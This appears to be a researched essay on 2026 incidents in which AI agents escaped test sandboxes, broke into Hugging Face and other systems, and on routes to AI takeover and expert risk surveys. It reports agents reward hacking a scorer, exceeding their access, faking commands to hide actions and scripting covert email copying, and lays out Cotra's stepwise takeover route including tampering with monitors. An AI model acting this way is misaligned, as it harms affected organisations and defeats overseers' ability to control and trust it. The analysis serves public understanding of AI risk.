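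The habit of going out of bounds also came from training. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular date, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took full control of the machine it was on and changed the date directly, and training rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI had not asked for such behaviour but repeatedly rewarded it, and it became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model.

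The 66 agents that sought computers or login details in general are the closest thing here to instrumental convergence. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them but hoped to find something useful, and their interest depended on that hope. For example, the agent that handed out so many assignments appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face once others found no link between its servers and the test. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had good reason to keep it. This supports the view that the agents were overreaching to complete a task, although so many runs ended suddenly that it is hard to know what the rest would have done next.

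### How far the investigation can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and it limited them to 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. In a footnote, they admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

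OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The period excluded the first message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators had also agreed not to examine how much damage the agents did, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last two questions matter most for predicting the next incident.

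The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no time to check the motive tags closely. The 97 for the scorer could include quite a few errors and still describe most of the agents, but the 21 for helping others could easily be half or double the true number. The message counts are more reliable because they come from a copy of the board itself. Even a perfect reading of the transcripts would cover only what the agents wrote, which may not be what determined their actions.

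### Broken out or left connected

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also had break-ins. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, they traced these to test environments that someone had wrongly left connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents worked their way around the barriers meant to contain them.

| Case in 2026 | Broke out or left connected? | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
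| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Broke out | Ran code on 41 servers and gained administrator control of several groups of machines |
| Anthropic | Left connected | Entered the systems of three organisations |
| Meta | Left connected | Entered one company's systems and changed something in them |
| Google | Left connected | Entered the systems of three companies |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | Entered a government portal for health data |

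Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI fuori controllo, cosa sapere prima di usarli* describes one of Anthropic's cases, in which a test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's web address. The agent attacked the real company, apparently as instructed. This was a serious failure by the people who set up the test, but it is weak evidence that the model was inclined to break rules.

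Google's case is less clear. A configuration error gave a Gemini model internet access it should not have had, and the model used public information and guessed login details to enter the systems of three real companies. A model told to hack a pretend company may reasonably assume that whatever it finds is part of the exercise. We would need to know whether the model had seen signs that the companies were real before counting the case as evidence of inclination.

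Meta's incident happened at Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for Meta. Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service and changed the systems of the business it had entered. Meta stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. That matters for judging how good the model is at escaping, but it made no difference to the company whose systems were changed.

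The Australian case is the hardest to classify. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had entered the country's national health data portal without authorisation in June. This may be a third kind of failure, in which agents are given a connection for one purpose and use it for another. Some of OpenAI's training tasks allowed limited web access, and the company has said of its wider review that some models used internet access in unintended ways, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* reports. If so, a more secure sandbox would not have prevented the entry, because the agents used access they had been given.

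### What OpenAI disclosed in the autumn

The July break-in was one of many incidents. In September OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure policy, according to Forlini's Fortune article *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). By 26 September it had also notified more than 100 organisations whose websites or systems its agents might have affected. They included four Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. Some agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed login details, while others had only turned public wiki pages into message boards, which then had to be cleaned up. OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expected to find more incidents.

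In October OpenAI described four further incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them. Sözcü reports another case, in which agents took 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded and copied them to outside hosting sites, where anyone with the link could open them. OpenAI could not notify the users because it had removed the information linking the images to their accounts. Any count of incidents therefore covers only those discovered so far and may be incomplete.

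One of the autumn cases shows more clearly how quickly people can intervene. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's summary of California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in. Two hours is much shorter than nine days, but it is still a sizeable part of the 13 hours in which the July agents went from one machine to several groups of servers. On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models, but according to the complaint the pause lasted only five days.

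Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed that complaint on 16 November. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, and asks the court for an injunction and financial penalties. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports the central allegation, that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times. According to the complaint, OpenAI gave investigators this figure but had made only 27 incidents public. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

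METR's catalogue lists 44 incidents. These totals cannot be directly compared or added together because they count different things. Each notice represents one affected organisation, and one incident can affect dozens of organisations or none. The complaint's 80 incidents are occasions when OpenAI allegedly lost control of agents in testing, and most may have involved no successful attack. The totals also cannot be turned into a rate without knowing how many runs took place without trouble. A company running millions of agents could have 80 incidents even if its rate of misbehaviour were very low.

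On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a problem that did not come from cheating on tests. After a reset of its context, the text it was working from, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, and the incident did no known harm. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an agent reads. If OpenAI is right, an attempt to make the model safer contributed to the problem.

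That week OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and internal records. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. This would cover some of what the August investigation left out, while training is still under way.

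### Had the agents gone rogue?

News reports routinely call the agents "rogue", but the word is disputed. Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He is suing OpenAI, so he has a reason to blame its management rather than its models. But he has a point, because calling an employee "rogue" usually implies that the employer could not have been expected to stop them, whereas OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the attack.

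The technology site Techdirt describes the break-in as reward hacking combined with poor containment, as do Archer and Suhendra, who think the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. Most of the evidence fits this description. The agents were trying to pass a test, training had rewarded similar shortcuts, and impossible tasks made them more likely to cheat. The agents' instructions and software also mattered a great deal. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could become more than 100 times rarer when the agents used the instructions and software that OpenAI provides to customers. OpenAI produced this result itself, on a test resembling the original incident, so it may not apply to other situations. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents were determined to escape regardless of their instructions.

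However, poor containment explains only why the agents got out, not why they tried. Reward hacking explains why they tried, but it is a kind of misalignment rather than an alternative to it. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Archer and Suhendra's suggestion that language models cannot tell when a plan has become absurd also needs qualifying. Some agents wrote that the plan was wrong, but went ahead because others were doing so. These agents recognised the problem, though their behaviour still looks more like following a story than like rebellion.

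Russell is more pessimistic. He said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and that OpenAI had lost "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to agents that escaped, broke into Hugging Face and then came back. Agents did take over OpenAI's research systems, though the company has not said what share of its computing was involved. Russell's account of their return is less accurate, because the agents of 19 July belonged to separate test runs and at least one group of them ran on a different model. OpenAI also says the intrusions into its own systems played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

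For about two weeks, OpenAI could not reliably constrain its agents, largely because it did not know what they were doing. This meets the European Union's definition of "loss of control". The incident does not meet the stricter definition used by Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI shut the agents down within days of understanding what was happening, and no published finding suggests that they resisted.

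Cotra has gone further than Russell, describing the events as "more than 50% of the way" to takeover, a remark she later clarified. The figure describes progress towards takeover, not its probability, which could still be low because the remaining steps may be much harder than those already taken. Her wider argument concerns how agents that had captured an AI company might then gain power outside it.

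Hundreds of agents had organised themselves without human direction, found previously unknown flaws, and gained administrator control of important systems at two companies before either knew who was responsible. A year earlier, many experts would have said all of this was beyond AI systems. Equally important, OpenAI's account of the break-in mentions no agent copying a model's weights to outside hardware, so they all depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. When the coordinators' runs ended on 12 July, the attack lost most of its force.

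They also had no reason to go further. Their project was to fool a scorer, and lasting control of OpenAI would have been a very roundabout way to do that. How reassuring this is depends on how hard it would be for training to produce a longer-lasting aim. The July agents had learned to break out of bounds, cooperate in secret and put the group's project ahead of their own task, though no one at OpenAI intended this.

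## Whether control of machines would displace people

The agents that broke into Hugging Face controlled some of its servers for about two days, but no government, bank or power station came under new control as a result. People have lost control of far more computers in the past and still governed their countries. Anyone who expects machines to displace people therefore has to explain how controlling computers would give machines power over the computers' owners.

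### Earlier takeovers of machines

On 2 November 1988, Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet. According to Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, he only wanted to measure the size of the network, but a mistake in the code slowed infected computers until they were useless. Within hours the worm had reached about 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. Morris considered releasing a second worm to stop the first, then realised he could no longer control the situation. University programmers analysed the worm and shared fixes within days, and the US Defense Department's research agency soon funded a permanent team to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

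The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected several million Windows computers, or as many as 15 million by some estimates. Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. Infected machines checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions, so a coalition of security companies and internet registries, the Conficker Working Group, registered or blocked the addresses first. In its own review, the group called this its biggest success and the millions of machines that stayed infected its biggest failure. Conficker reached computers in the British and French armed forces, but its makers did little with it beyond sending spam and selling fake security software.

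In 2016 criminals used a program called Mirai to hijack household devices such as routers and cameras and control them together as a botnet. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, their target was Sony's PlayStation Network, but the attack also hit Dyn, a company that helps computers find websites. Amazon, Reddit, Twitter and others went offline for many users in the United States and Europe. Sony estimated its loss at about $2.7 million in net revenue.

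None of these programs tested what an intruder seeking political power could do. NotPetya, a destructive program released in June 2017, came closer. The American and British governments say Russia's military released it against Ukraine, where Russia was already fighting a war. It disabled banks, ministries and shipping terminals and caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide, by the White House's estimate, but Ukraine's government continued to govern.

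The number of machines an intruder controls is evidently a poor measure of its power over people. Silicon Prairies also presents the Morris worm as somewhat reassuring, a lucky accident that let institutions prepare for deliberate attacks, and expresses hope that the Hugging Face break-in will do the same. But after 20 years of preparation, Conficker still spread through a flaw that already had a patch.

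### What an adaptive system would change

Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* explains that the Toronto researchers' AI worm could return to a machine through a second flaw after the first was repaired. Nicolas Papernot, one of the researchers, said that hackers used to concentrate on the most valuable targets because their time and computing power were limited. A worm that runs on its victims' computers would need almost none of the hacker's own time or computing power for each further attack.

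Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that adaptable malware isn't new. The Mirai malware already worked on many kinds of device, but a person had to prepare it for each one. AI might do that work instead, though Bailey doesn't think Anthropic's experiments showed this "in a compelling way". He expects AI to change the economics between attackers and defenders rather than to do anything new.

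Bailey is probably right about break-ins, but displacement depends more on what happens afterwards. Machines infected with Conficker relied on instructions from its makers, so they could do little once cut off from them. An AI system on the same machines could look for money, write to people or change its plans when defenders blocked it, but it would need much more computing power. GLM-5.2, the model that carried out Anthropic's replication test, has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. No smaller open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. In October 2026, therefore, a botnet of cheap devices could not be both large and clever.

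Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, argue in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that most cybercriminals use simple methods and that the hard part is making money from a break-in. Better hacking would not remove that difficulty. A system that wanted to rule would have to use stolen computers to gain people's obedience, which is harder to get than money.

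### Power, chips and repair

Computers depend on physical work that people do, such as keeping power stations running, replacing failed parts and building the few factories that make the most advanced chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on 16,384 chips, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware. If 200 of those stops each meant one failed chip, the data centre would, without repairs, lose about 8 per cent of its chips a year and half of them in a little over eight years. A power cut would stop the data centre much sooner, since backup generators typically hold enough fuel for a day or two.

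A system that planned to survive would therefore have a strong reason not to kill the people who maintain it, at least until machines could replace them. That reason wouldn't protect people from a system that doesn't plan that far ahead. The Korea Times lists identifying a lethal pathogen and disrupting food and energy networks among the routes to catastrophe. An agent pursuing a narrow task, or obeying an owner who wants to kill people, might do either without considering its electricity supply.

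An AI system that needed people could still rule them. Medieval landlords ruled the serfs they depended on for food, and the machines Samuel Butler imagined came to dominate the people who fed and repaired them. Workers could use the system's dependence on them as leverage only if they knew there was something to resist and could act together. If they cut the power to a data centre, they would also cut off any hospitals and shops that relied on its services.

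The philosopher Toby Ord gives a different reply in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*. He calls it a misconception that an AI system would need robots to take control. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by using words to persuade millions of people to fight for them, and a system could likewise "entice or coerce" people into doing physical work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions among the things a powerful AI could do through an ordinary computer.

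This argument is convincing for small jobs, since a courier paid to move a server need not know who is paying, but less so for ruling a country. Ord's three conquerors were rare successes among the many people who tried, and each had lieutenants who expected to share in the victory. An AI system would have to find people willing to help it rule, or hide its aims from thousands of helpers who might leave once they found out.

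### Robots

Robots could eventually do the work without anyone's cooperation, but there are not many of them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, roughly one for every 770 workers in the world, and most do a narrow job in one place. Most market researchers estimate that fewer than 20,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025. Ten times that number in 2026 would still be fewer than 200,000, and the United States alone has more than 700,000 electricians.

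These numbers could rise quickly if AI improved the design of robots and car factories switched to making them. Ford made a similar switch in the Second World War. Its Willow Run plant in Michigan was turning out about one bomber an hour in 1944, but only around three years after construction began, and with the government paying. Robots also need hands that can cope with a rusted bolt or a flooded basement, which is harder to achieve than making more robots. So software could become very capable years before it could maintain its own hardware. During those years it would depend on companies and governments choosing to build the robots, which they might do gladly if the robots made money.

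### Slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect such choices to take a long time. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to adopt them and spreading them through the economy. If a new model read X-rays better than doctors do, somebody would still have to turn it into a product, win approval for it, persuade hospitals to buy it and reorganise the staff around it, and each stage would limit how fast its use could spread. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and predict that its largest effects will take decades. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and supervising AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

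The essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities. It recommends resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from shocks, over drastic restrictions designed for a superintelligence that may never exist. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank audience, Narayanan says of our preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

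*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain why people read it, but it is not evidence against the prediction.

A better objection is that slow adoption protects people only from systems that can't do harm until customers adopt them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were still in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this in their September 2026 essay. They write that they gave too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as cybersecurity. AI companies themselves have adopted agents quickly, and at Anthropic agents already write most of the code.

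The two men think other parts of their view have held up. They had predicted continuity, meaning that dangerous behaviour would become visible while it was still fairly harmless, giving society time to react. They think the July agents fit this prediction because the agents were far from causing serious harm and were "incompetent at hiding their traces". AI as Normal Technology adds that the public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small.

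Cotra, who studied the agents' transcripts, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She notes that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not human investigators, so their poor concealment is weak evidence of how well they could have hidden from people. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. These looked like small and fairly obvious trials, but Cotra says more extensive faking would have been harder to detect. Continuity is reassuring only if the next agents are also easy to catch, which can't be determined from agents that weren't hiding from people.

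Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen control, meaning safeguards outside the model, such as restricted access and monitoring. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that extra investment in control is more likely to help than extra investment in giving models the right goals. They also want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. This advice is sensible and would help whether or not models are misaligned. But their cautious optimism again depends on companies using these methods, and they had just admitted they were wrong to assume companies would.

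### Defenders and rival systems

Defenders can use AI as well. According to Engadget, Anthropic says its Mythos model helped uncover more than 10,000 flaws and made the company's partners more than ten times as fast at finding them. Cloudflare, which protects other companies' websites, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 it considered high or critical in severity.

Finding a flaw does not repair it, as Conficker showed, and nobody may ever update a cheap television box. Filters that stop a model from helping attackers can also hinder defenders, because both need to examine the same flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is plausible that better agents will shift the advantage towards attackers, though they consider the evidence uncertain. In a fight over who governs, however, defenders only need to keep control of the systems that run power grids, payments and armed forces, and they can disconnect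 some of these from the internet or operate them by hand. Utilities and armies cannot do this if they have given up the staff and equipment it requires.

Another reason for reassurance is that rival companies and countries will build many AI systems, which may obstruct one another. The July agents' teamwork is some evidence against this. But those agents all came from one company and were taking the same test, so their cooperation is weaker evidence that a Chinese company's agents would join forces with an American company's.

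Even rivalry between AI systems might not help people much. Competition between European empires in the 19th century sped up the conquest of Africa. Ethiopia did use the rivalry to buy modern weapons, and it defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Its rulers could exploit this rivalry because they had an army of their own, which is an argument for governments keeping some ability to act without AI.

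### Ord's comparison with other species

The sceptical arguments give reasons to expect people to keep control but do not cover how people might lose it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two authors say they have no expertise in AI, calls for closer scrutiny of the actual pathways to catastrophe. Ord describes one of the most explicit of these pathways.

Ord starts from the observation that humans decide the future of chimpanzees and blackbirds because of our mental abilities. If we built a system that surpassed us in almost every domain, we would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth. Ord doesn't think this alone would be fatal, since people might find ways to stay in control, but he says the few researchers looking for such ways have found it harder than they expected.

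The comparison between humans and other apes shows that physical strength does not guarantee control, but it is weaker as a forecast about AI. People design AI systems, test them and supply their electricity, whereas chimpanzees had no such influence over humans. Humans also came to dominate other species by pooling knowledge over thousands of generations. An AI system would therefore have to overcome a whole civilisation, with its libraries, armies and other computers, and could fail even if it were far cleverer than any individual.

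In Ord's example of how an AI system could gain power, the system first hides thousands of backup copies of itself on insecure computers. It then takes over millions more machines, steals money from the bank accounts it finds, and recruits people through blackmail, propaganda or wages. He says it would then be as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld and much harder to eliminate. When he wrote this in 2020, no AI system could do any of it. By 2026, open-weight models had copied themselves between weakly protected machines in a laboratory.

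Ord notes that human criminals have already taken all of these steps, which is good evidence that they are possible. But no criminal network has gone on to rule the world, and the next step, from criminal power to global power, is the weakest part of the argument. Ord suggests that the system might run billions of cooperating copies, make itself far more intelligent, invent new weapons, manipulate world leaders, or have its human followers use weapons of mass destruction. Most of these require abilities well beyond those of any criminal, so the criminal precedent offers little support for this step.

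### Amodei's warning

Amodei's September 2026 warning concerns a much earlier point on this route. In an essay quoted by Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face attack could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He mentions hundreds of billions of dollars in possible damage, and expects the scale to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

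This is a warning about what a swarm might be able to do if it were about as misaligned as the July agents and more capable. It isn't a prediction that people will lose their governments by September 2027. Damage of $300 billion would be 30 times the White House's estimate of the damage from NotPetya, but about a quarter of 1 per cent of a year's world output. Headlines about AI taking over the internet can lead readers to confuse an economic disaster of this kind with human displacement.

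The word "persistent" in the warning is doubtful. A swarm running on an AI company's servers would lose its computing power when the company switched it off. One running on hijacked household devices would have very little computing power to start with, as Zhou and Freeman's television boxes showed. A swarm could also use other companies' data centres, but the owners would probably notice when paying customers found the chips busy. A botnet that lasts is harder to build than one that only spreads, though a swarm might still cause enormous damage before any of this stopped it.

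Amodei proposes three steps to slow the AI industry down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that Anthropic has committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. This gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). The other two are waivers from American antitrust law, so that companies can set safety standards together, and cooperation with authoritarian governments, so that Chinese companies don't speed up while American ones hold back. Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

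Some critics have dismissed such warnings as hype. Breakthrough Journal also mentions the suspicion that AI companies want to slow down because the race has become ruinously expensive. Either motive would be a reason to check Amodei's claims but would not make a large botnet less feasible.

### A captured AI company

Cotra's route avoids the problem of finding outside hardware, because the agents never leave the AI company. When she described the July attack as more than halfway to a takeover, she was comparing it with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents altered a test or opened an answer file. She expects another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness to produce agents that try hard to stay hidden inside the company. The rest of her route runs as follows:

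1. Agents set up a hidden operation on the company's own computers. Cotra wrote in late August 2026 that the leading agents would probably be able to do this within six months.
2. They tamper with the security and monitoring systems that might expose them.
3. The company, suspecting nothing, keeps buying chips and training stronger models. The hidden agents draw these models in and try to align them with the swarm's interests.
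4. Staff hand over more and more of the work until the swarm controls the company's operations and the design of future models.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's systems, which allows the swarm to seize power by force.

This route answers several of the sceptical arguments. Employees supply the electricity and repairs because they think they are working for the company. Nobody needs to build robots for the early stages. Adoption may be slow elsewhere, but it is fastest where the route begins. Cotra's six-month estimate is for the ability to take the first step, not for the whole route.

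The weakest step in this scenario is the long wait between the hidden operation and the dependence of governments. Armies buy equipment slowly, and the swarm would have to escape notice the whole time. If the company had a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each month, the chance of its staying hidden for three years would be about 2 per cent. If the monthly chance of discovery were 2 per cent, the chance of its staying hidden would be about 48 per cent. Tampering with the monitors is meant to lower the chance of discovery, and it could work at a company where AI systems check nearly everything and people see only a few records. Outside evaluators with their own tools would raise that chance again, as would a single employee who asked why some chips were always busy.

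The swarm would also have to pass its aim on to several generations of stronger models, any of which might betray it or pursue different goals. Governments could refuse to rely on one supplier. Buying from three companies would make the swarm's task much harder, unless agents had taken control of all three or the companies' models began to cooperate.

### Gradual handover

People might also lose control without any swarm, theft or deception. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made the modern case for this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to listen even to people they would prefer to ignore.

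If taxes on wages supplied half of a government's revenue, a general strike would threaten half its income. If AI did most of the work and wage taxes supplied only 5 per cent, the same strike would hardly matter, and the government could ignore the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil money, whose rulers often need their citizens' consent less. They add that losses of human influence can reinforce one another. Companies that replace staff with AI grow richer and can spend more on lobbying, while AI-written news and entertainment shape what voters want. Each decision to delegate to AI may look reasonable to the person making it, since a firm or country that refuses risks falling behind its competitors.

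People could end up with no say even if no AI system were misaligned in the usual sense and every system did what its owner asked, so better security and more obedient models would not be enough to prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor predict instead that many jobs will consist of controlling AI, but that holds only if the supervisors can understand and overrule the systems they supervise. A manager who approves 500 recommendations a day, for example, has only nominal control.

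The weakest step in the argument is from people being unnecessary to people being powerless. Norway was an established democracy when it found its oil, and it stayed one. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work but are among the most influential voters. Laws, property and habits can keep people powerful after their labour stops mattering, and voters who saw the change coming could tax AI companies or reserve certain decisions for humans. A slow handover would also give people more time to reconsider than a swarm would.

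These examples weaken Kulveit and colleagues' case but don't refute it. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and defend its borders. Pensioners have allies among workers who expect to retire, and they depend on soldiers and officials to carry out what voters decide. Nobody knows how long votes and property rights would last if machines did nearly all of that work as well, because no country has been in that position.

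## What experts believe and where they part

There are no past cases from which to calculate the chance that AI will displace people, so any number an expert gives is a judgement. Several groups have collected these judgements, and their results depend a good deal on whom they asked and how they worded the question.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, starting in 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. It asked about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers to three versions of the question. Each participant saw only one version.

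| What might happen, in the 2023 survey | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes only one of the routes that the first one covers, so it cannot be more likely. Yet its median was twice as high, perhaps because naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. The doubling exaggerates the inconsistency, since people tend to answer in round numbers and a few different answers can move a median from 5 to 10 per cent. The means are much closer. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, news headlines then reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, which left out the part of the question about disempowerment.

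AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report on the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. On the first version of the question, the median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

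Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers put the chance of something this bad at 1 per cent or less, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That fairly describes the spread, but half the researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, so the field does not agree that the risk is negligible.

Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, so their views are unknown. If they were half as likely as those who replied to give a 10 per cent chance or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 per cent instead of 51. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts compared reply rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. This is mildly reassuring, but worried and unworried people within each group might still have replied at different rates. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial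 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that supplied the addresses.

The same researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. The date moved closer each time, which suggests that the earlier respondents underestimated progress. But when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the answer in 2024 was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and either date is best quoted with the other.

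Researchers who give a high estimate of extinction risk may still worry more about other harms. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can reasonably put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked what speed would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace.

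### What counts as a catastrophe

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports a survey of the institute's regular panel conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of predicting world events accurately. FRI asked them about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years. They gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

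| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts. The table excludes an AI system taking power without killing anyone, which would count as disempowerment, and includes a catastrophe that kills a billion people, which would not be extinction.

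To get a single figure from the table, a reader has to estimate how likely rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) earlier presented 23 per cent as that probability. According to a discussion under FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, it had actually asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario, and 23 per cent was the average answer. An expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23 per cent of colleagues to call it rapid. FRI corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error.

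Estimates are much higher for less severe harms. The same panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who usually give lower estimates than the experts, said 70 per cent. Both groups thought the most likely cause was an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

The effect of the definition is even clearer in a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 272 experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. FRI's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by that year at 1 per cent or less. The two groups may not disagree much, because FRI's threshold was about 800 million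 deaths, while the MIT study's was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy.

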